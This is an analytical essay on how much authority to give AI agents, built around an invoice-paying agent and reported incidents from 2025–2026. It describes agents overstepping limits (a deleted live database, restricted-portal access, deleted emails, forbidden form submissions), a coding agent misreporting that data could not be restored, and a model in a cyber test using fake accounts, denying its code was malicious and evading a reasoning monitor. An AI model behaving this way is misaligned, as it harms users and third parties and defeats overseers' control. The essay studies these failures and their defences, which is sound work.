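Retesting takes little work if the company keeps a set of invoices with known answers. It should hold some back from the engineers and add new ones regularly, because repeatedly adjusting the agent to the same invoices will eventually raise its score without improving the agent. If the vendor doesn't announce model changes, the company can run a few known invoices every morning and look for unexpected differences, which will catch large changes but probably not small ones.

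### Trust without new evidence

A period without incidents can look like proof of competence even when nothing has tested the agent. If the company receives six fraudulent invoices a year, an agent that misses half of them has a 47% chance of missing none in 90 days. The finance manager would then see a clean record at renewal and might raise the limit because of it.

People tend to check an agent's work less as its track record gets longer, and users of coding agents often do this. They then find fewer mistakes, which makes the record look even better. A company can prevent this by keeping the number of random checks fixed, however well the agent seems to be doing. Planting a fake fraud every few weeks would also show whether the agent and the staff still catch fraud.

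Easy work can also hide poor performance on hard work. In Taiwan, about two-thirds of the rated cases were routine, and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found that residents scored a third of a level lower on the non-routine ones. A resident assessed mostly on routine cases would look readier than one with a harder mix. Suppose the invoice agent gets 0.1% of domestic invoices wrong but 8% of foreign ones, which make up 5% of the total. Its overall error rate is just under 0.5%, low enough for $5,000 payments, but the agent is unfit to pay foreign invoices at all. Counting errors separately for each group would reveal this, but the company has to suspect a difference before it knows which groups to separate.

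The opposite failure is a temporary restriction that becomes permanent, as often happens with military checklists and approvals. If the agent no longer does the restricted work, it may not produce the evidence that would justify lifting the restriction.

Every demotion should therefore come with a written cause, a test that would reverse it and a date by which a named person must decide. Meanwhile, the agent can continue to draft the payments it used to make, so that staff can compare its work with the clerk's. Restoring authority too readily is also a mistake, because the agent may then repeatedly lose and regain it around the same threshold. Shajari suggests a waiting period to prevent this.

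### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has gained authority to operate in stages, by place and type of road. It began on city streets in limited areas. Employees were riding in its driverless cars on freeways in 2024, and the public could do so from November 2025 in parts of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo has far more safety data than an invoice company could collect. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

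On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

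The ban is compatible with the safety record. Injury crashes measure how well a car avoids hurting people, whereas driving around a police blockade is closer to an agent overstepping its limits. Most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets, since freeway rides had been open to the public for only a few months of that period. Freeway closures are also rare, so even a large record may contain few of them.

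Limiting the ban to freeways kept a service for which the evidence was much stronger. Waymo's own pause went further than the state's order, which makes sense if its cars elsewhere share the same software and could make the same mistake. The ban may reduce safety because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, but the overall crash record isn't enough to determine whether those drivers are more dangerous on freeways too.

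California would learn more about whether to lift the ban from trials in which self-driving cars repeatedly encounter cones, closed ramps and police officers directing traffic. The trials would start on a test track, then move to freeways with a safety driver. Millions more miles on open roads would be poor evidence for lifting the ban.

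## When authority outruns competence

The invoice agent's limits work because somebody chose them before the agent started. In the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026, the agents' permissions went far beyond the authority anyone had decided to give them, and usually beyond their demonstrated competence as well. The principals had rarely granted too much authority, since few of them had entitled the agent to do what it did.

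### A database and an inbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from the programming company Replit. After about a week he declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

The freeze had withdrawn the agent's authority to make changes, but the agent could still write to the live database, and Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. The agent had shown some competence by building a lot of the app quickly, but it had also covered up bugs with invented data, which was a good reason to give it less access.

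The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Being able to undo an action lowers the potential loss only if the principal knows it can be undone, and the agent that caused the damage is a poor source of advice on that. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

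In the second case, in February 2026, Meta safety director Summer Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, which is almost exactly what Emily wanted. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the harness had to condense the conversation history to make room, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails. From her phone, Yue told it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to her computer and stopped it.

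Yue had weeks of good evidence, but it all came from an inbox too small for the harness to condense anything. Another thousand successes there would have lowered the upper bound on the error rate without revealing this fault. She called the incident a rookie mistake and said the earlier success had made her overconfident.

### A restricted health portal

On 18 June 2026, a research model at OpenAI entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, OpenAI told the responsible agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task and accessed both public and non-public data.

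The damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody believed "at this stage" that it had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and texts, describes delays in Canberra too.

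A health research task plausibly authorises an agent to read published statistics. No instructions could authorise it to open a government's restricted files, because OpenAI had no right to those files and a principal can't delegate authority it doesn't have. The agent had the technical ability to reach the portal and get past its restrictions, but skill at finding data is no evidence that an agent will leave restricted data alone. A test that scored the agent only on how much relevant data it found might have rewarded the breach.

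The agent may have mistaken the files for public ones, or it may have recognised the restriction and worked around it. Public statements about the case don't establish which happened, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

### Cyber tests that reached real people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models can do before they are released to the public. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

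In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), suggests that the agent had mistaken the project for part of its challenge. The agent invented people to vouch for the code. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It also planned to wait before posting a supportive comment from a second fake account, so that the comment would look independent. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

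AISI had authorised the agents to attack a simulated network but had not told them to leave real people alone. It had given them access to any public site so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given these two choices.

The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also left the agent believing that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs.

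Anthropic has reported four incidents from its cyber tests in which the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. For three of them, researchers tried to find the cause by experiment. They restarted the model from chosen points in the record, changed the evidence it saw and observed whether it acted differently. If a false belief caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should stop it.

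The results differed by model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model believed it was working on a copy of the internet and stopped when it realised it wasn't. This may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

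Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Pursuing the task therefore seems to have distorted how the model read the evidence.

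Anthropic first said that its models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. A model asked to explain its behaviour will produce a plausible account whether or not the account is true, so the same caution applies to Replit's agent, which told Lemkin that it had "panicked".

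In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. An agent that can't abort has one fewer harmless option, so a harness should always let it stop and report failure.

### A police tip and a government form

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone matching the description nearby, although the page described nobody. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The site had never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false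 tip* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but they didn't bar submitting forms, so it could send any form on the open web. Claude could competently write example text, but the job also required it to judge which examples would be harmless once a real person received them. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone. Most people doing this job would still have skipped the homicide tip page without a rule telling them to.

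*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports another case, in which Claude submitted forms on a federal website despite an explicit instruction not to. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) identifies them as visa forms. A rule against submitting forms might have prevented the false tip, but such a rule isn't enough on its own, since Claude broke one in the visa case.

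In a third case, Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and got data from a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and considers the real-world impact minimal.

### Five causes

One way to tell whether competence was the problem is to ask whether a more skilful agent would have avoided the harm. In AISI's most serious case, more skill would probably have made things worse, because the attack failed only when the maintainer saw through it. In Philadelphia, a more skilful agent might have understood where the form led.

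| Cause | Clearest cases | Failure of competence? | What would have stopped the harm | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access wider than the task | Replit, Medicare, AISI | No, the principal or vendor set the access | A login for the development copy only, or a list of approved sites | Showing that the agent does its task accurately |
| Evidence from conditions unlike those of use | Yue's inbox, AISI's old view of internet access | Competence was unproven | A trial on a full-size copy of the inbox, or new tests for each model | More trials under the old conditions |
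| Instructions lost during long work | Yue's inbox | Yes, of the model and harness together | Software that requires approval for every deletion | Wording the instruction more firmly at the start |
| Mistaken beliefs about consequences or scope | Opus 4.7, probably the police tip | Yes | A clear list of permitted targets, enforced by the network | Trusting the agent to notice its own mistake |
| Limits understood but overstepped | Probably the visa forms and the unpaid data, possibly Replit | No | Enforced limits, or a test with temptations before release | Repeating the rule, or a more capable model |

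Most incidents had more than one cause. Yue's agent had permission to delete, had been tested on too small a scale, and ran in a harness that could lose instructions. Fixing any one of these problems would have prevented the loss or made it much less likely, even if she hadn't predicted exactly how the agent would fail.

Excess access contributed to every case, and a principal can fix it without understanding why the agent misbehaved. After its own inquiry, AISI (2026) likewise concluded that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and revised how it designs evaluations before it resumed its riskiest tests. The technology site btw.media similarly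 argues that Anthropic's first three incidents had different immediate causes, but that in each one no independent system checked whether the agent was authorised to act on the destination.

Narrow access can make an agent less useful. A research agent confined to ten approved websites will miss useful data on other sites. Narrow access also can't prevent mistakes within the task. If Yue had wanted the agent to delete promotional emails without asking, it would have needed permission to delete and could still have picked the wrong ones. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have reduced the damage in either case, much as the invoice agent's daily limit does. She would also have needed a stop button that worked from her phone.

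The evidence about Yue's agent was genuine but didn't apply to her real inbox. ACCA makes the same distinction for a trading agent in a market crash. A full-size trial would probably have revealed the problem before the agent had access to anything valuable. She could have run it on a copy of her inbox with deletion switched off, then read the list of what it tried to delete. This is the parallel work suggested for invoices, and it would have taken an afternoon.

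Losing an instruction is a failure of competence if competence is a property of the model and harness together, even though the model may have followed every instruction still in its context. Repeating the instruction every few minutes would have helped, but a rule in the software that holds the mail login is safer because it doesn't depend on what remains in the model's context. For the same reason, the invoice agent could not exceed its $5,000 cap even if the cap dropped out of its context.

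Mistaken beliefs are hard to distinguish from deliberate overstepping. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when it had better information about its authority, so naming the permitted targets in its instructions would probably have prevented most of the harm. Mythos 5 responded much less to evidence. A principal using a model like that needs limits that hold whatever the model believes, and a test that includes temptations to overstep.

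Reading a model's stated reasons is a weak safeguard when those reasons are biased. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, on the records of its own incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Anthropic designed that classifier to ignore the agent's explanations, and the Mythos 5 case supports that choice.

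Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal behaviour this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When researchers later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in about 30%. A handful of runs would have exposed the problem in Mythos 5, but only if somebody had thought of the scenario. The main weakness of testing with temptations is that it depends on testers thinking of the right scenarios, which is a reason to restrict an agent's access even after it passes.

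The fixes announced after these incidents also need testing on new cases. Anthropic reports that its new tools blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but its engineers already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which the agent could have failed. Neither count is available for AI agents in general.

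Anthropic's figures show how much the second count matters. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million records of many kinds confirmed a fourth incident and found no others of similar severity. That is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower, although the models hadn't changed. Most of the added records gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone. In the scenario built to recreate the temptation, the rate for Mythos 5 was about 80%. None of these figures measures the chance that Claude will overstep on an ordinary task. btw.media objects even to the first calculation, because the 141,000 runs involved different models, tests and configurations.

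The AISI runs look more like a controlled sample, but their overall rate of 8% hides large differences between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the nine runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one. All of the runs took place with safety filters off, which is not how the public uses these models.

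The count of failures is incomplete too. Anthropic took more than ten weeks to discover the police tip, and it found the fourth cyber incident only when it searched records it had missed the first time. An organisation that never searches its records will report no failures. Slow discovery also weakens a daily loss limit, because losses add up until someone notices the fault. If the invoice company took as long to discover a fault as Anthropic did, its $40,000 daily limit would allow a loss of almost $3 million.

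Reporting also varies with publicity and law. Stan reports that the White House now requires disclosure, so the number of published incidents could rise even if agents behave better. Companies may also investigate more thoroughly after a rival's scandal. A rise in published incidents could therefore mean more misbehaviour, more agents in use or fuller reporting.

### What surveys of companies add

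Surveys cover ordinary businesses, which rarely publish their incidents. Cross reports that 49.8% of the security and technology professionals in a 2026 Salt Security survey had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. Dimensional Research surveyed 353 IT professionals in 2025 for the security company SailPoint, and 80% of them said that their companies' agents had taken unintended actions.

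Both sponsors sell products that are more attractive if agents seem dangerous. The two questions also differ. An unintended action may be an ordinary mistake within the agent's authority, and a suspected action may not have happened. The drop from 80% to about 50% is therefore not evidence that agents have improved.

These percentages also depend on how many agents each organisation runs. If every agent has a 1% chance of overstepping in a year, independently of the others, an organisation with 70 agents has about a 50% chance of at least one incident, and an organisation with 700 is almost certain to have at least one. A large organisation could therefore report an incident every year even if its agents are more reliable than those of a smaller organisation that reports none.

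In a study published in October 2026 by IBM, which sells software for governing AI, only 37% of executives said their governance frameworks were designed to scale with their use of agents, according to Cross. The figure reflects executives' opinions of their own rules, and those who have thought hard about the problem may answer more pessimistically.

None of these results shows how many organisations let agents act without sign-off, and a single percentage wouldn't describe it well. The invoice company's agents can act without sign-off on a $200 bill but not on a $9,000 one, so the company could truthfully answer yes or no. A more useful survey would ask which actions need approval, how large a loss is possible without it, and whether software enforces the rule or the agent is only instructed to follow it.

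## When competence outruns authority

Requiring a person to approve every action would have prevented most of these incidents, if the person read each request properly. But people soon stop reading the requests, and a capable agent gets much less done when it has to wait for approval.

### What approval costs

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an overnight job at Nuro, a self-driving company. An engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. If it had stopped at 10:15 p.m. to wait for permission to run one command, it would have done only 15 minutes of work by morning.

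Approving a command takes seconds, so the main drawback of requiring approval is the wait. How much the wait matters depends on the work. German tank units lost their best chance to move on D-Day while they waited for permission, but approving an invoice a day later usually makes no difference.

Vorwerck reports that Claude Code runs nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode, where a classifier approves actions, as it did under the old default. Anthropic also found that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Output rose much less than the time between interruptions, perhaps because people at their desks can answer a prompt quickly. Auto mode's effect on output may be smaller than 25%, since the customers who adopted it could have been more productive to begin with.

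### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed account of how much freedom people give agents. It covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code usually worked for only about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. But the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users brought different work.

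People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic thinks experienced users had switched from checking each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

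That is probably part of the explanation, but the interruption figures are weak evidence of careful oversight. If experienced users' runs last 1.8 times as long, they interrupt no more often per minute than beginners do. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common was the user wanting to correct the agent or supply technical information (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). These reasons are mostly about getting the work done well. Watching also doesn't help much with an action that takes a second, and Yue couldn't stop her inbox agent from her phone even after she noticed the problem.

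Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Users often find it easier to choose well between approaches than to decide whether to approve an unfamiliar command.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

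Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It gives three reasons:

- The longest runs grew steadily, without jumping whenever a new model came out.
- Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
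- METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time, but only one run in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

The comparison with METR is the weakest of these, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The five-hour figure is the time a person would need, while the 42-minute figure is how long the agent ran. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would leave no gap. The typical run of 45 seconds doesn't show that anyone was holding the agent back either, since many requests are small.

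The steady growth is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average, and people take time to switch to a new model, so a jump in ability could look like a gradual rise. The internal figures are more useful because they include results. But Anthropic released new models during those months, so agents may have needed less help because they had become more competent, not because people had been too cautious before. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

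The move to auto mode is better evidence. When a classifier replaced most approval prompts, runs became nine times as long, which suggests that the prompts had been cutting them short. The longer runs don't show that the agent did the additional work well.

Data on real work give reason to doubt that agents have much unused competence on long tasks. Naam found that agents' horizons on OpenAI's internal work were already far shorter than on benchmarks, and that from June to October they grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Someone who infers unused competence from benchmarks will therefore tend to overestimate it, and by a growing margin.

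Overall, I would expect the overhang to be large for small, reversible actions and much smaller for long pieces of work.

The invoice company can measure its overhang, which is the authority that test results would justify but the company hasn't granted. If the agent has passed its test for $5,000 payments and the clerk still checks all 800 small invoices, the overhang takes up 40 hours of the clerk's time each month. If the company has never run the test, it doesn't know whether it has an overhang.

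### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" to describe people approving so many requests that they stop paying close attention. In August 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those commands were probably safe. Users' efforts to avoid the strict default are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June, about half of command-line users had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, leaving no approval step.

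*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. A few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, so even an attentive reviewer can't tell much from the prompt. Because the paper covers only cases of damage, its figures don't show how often switching off prompts leads to harm.

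A system that learns from past approvals could make matters worse. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If the system treats those clicks as signs of trust, it will ask even less often. Refusing too much is also risky, because agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, and the new route may be worse. At Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

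Attackers may also exploit tired reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Microsoft has argued that people should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

### People compared with an automated check

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands.

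| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain was small because testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

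Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. Even fresh testers missed more than four in five, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Fewer prompts would help, but people also need prompts that explain what a command will do.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, and the testers' results give a rough idea of when. Suppose an agent issues one dangerous command late in a session of 300 commands. If every command needs approval, the person will catch it about 5% of the time. If a filter sends only ten commands for approval, the person is less fatigued and catches 17% of the dangerous ones they see. The filter is safer than requiring approval for everything if it has more than a 29% chance of sending the dangerous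 command to the person.

The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own code, so they probably read less carefully than a developer whose company's database was at risk. Still, they would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, where users did have something at stake. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the users had chosen which mode to use, an AI model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not be typical.

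Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it benefits commercially when customers let agents run for longer. The dangerous commands in its comparison were clear, and auto mode did much worse when Ji and colleagues gave it deliberately ambiguous requests. Users might do better than auto mode on those requests because they know what they meant. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the testers blocked. It is good evidence that routine clicking offers little protection, but weaker evidence that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer.

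Even given this result, Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves makes sense if the reviewer sees only a few important requests and expects them to be risky. One engineer Vorwerck quotes uses auto mode for most work but checks every step by hand when the agent is changing cloud infrastructure. Two others require approval before the agent sends anything to another person. Nobody has yet shown how much better people review when requests are few and expected to be risky, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

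### When a person has the final say

Researchers have studied a similar question in medicine and other fields by comparing a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

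The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In a similar experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to ignore the AI.

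Most of those systems are now old, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the shortfall drops to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

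Medical trials suggest that how much doctors gain from AI depends heavily on how they work with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system in which they and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from the combined scores. Clinicians using this system gained much of the AI's advantage, but there is no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

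Wrong advice can also mislead experts. In another experiment covered by the review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Real systems may make fewer mistakes, but rarer mistakes could be even harder to notice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

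These findings count against having a clerk approve every payment from an agent that is better at the job. They aren't conclusive, because most of the experiments measure average performance, while a principal also cares about how much each mistake costs. Suppose the agent gets 10 of 1,000 payments wrong, and the clerk catches five of these but also stops 20 good ones. Wrong outcomes rise from 10 to 25, so accuracy falls from 99% to 97.5%. But if each wrong payment loses $5,000 and each delay costs $20, the clerk prevents $25,000 in losses and causes $400 in delay costs. Even if checking all 1,000 payments costs $20,000, the company is $4,600 better off.

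### Why authority should still lag behind competence

A principal can act only on demonstrated competence, so some of an agent's competence will go unused when the principal doesn't know how good the agent is. More testing reduces how much goes unused.

Caution is most important for actions that can't be undone, and an agent can ask for approval of those without interrupting people often. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would make eight requests, few enough for a person to read properly. However, nearly half of the sample was software work, and the share of irreversible actions may well be higher in finance or customer service.

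Someone also has to be accountable for what the agent does. An approval supports accountability only if the person understood the request and could reasonably have refused it, which is doubtful after dozens of requests in one afternoon. Asking users to approve plans may work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, but the higher rate suggests that they read plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. The company would still need enforced limits, because an agent can depart from an approved plan.

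Finally, a clerk who only approves payments may gradually lose the ability to process them. Little evidence shows how quickly this happens to experienced professionals, although Vaccaro and colleagues cite a high-school mathematics study that found AI without safeguards can harm learning. Skill also matters for oversight. When the advice on mammograms was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones.

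The company could have the clerk process 50 randomly chosen invoices a month without seeing the agent's drafts. At $30 each, this would cost $1,500 a month. It would give the company an independent check on the agent and someone who could take over if the vendor withdrew the model.
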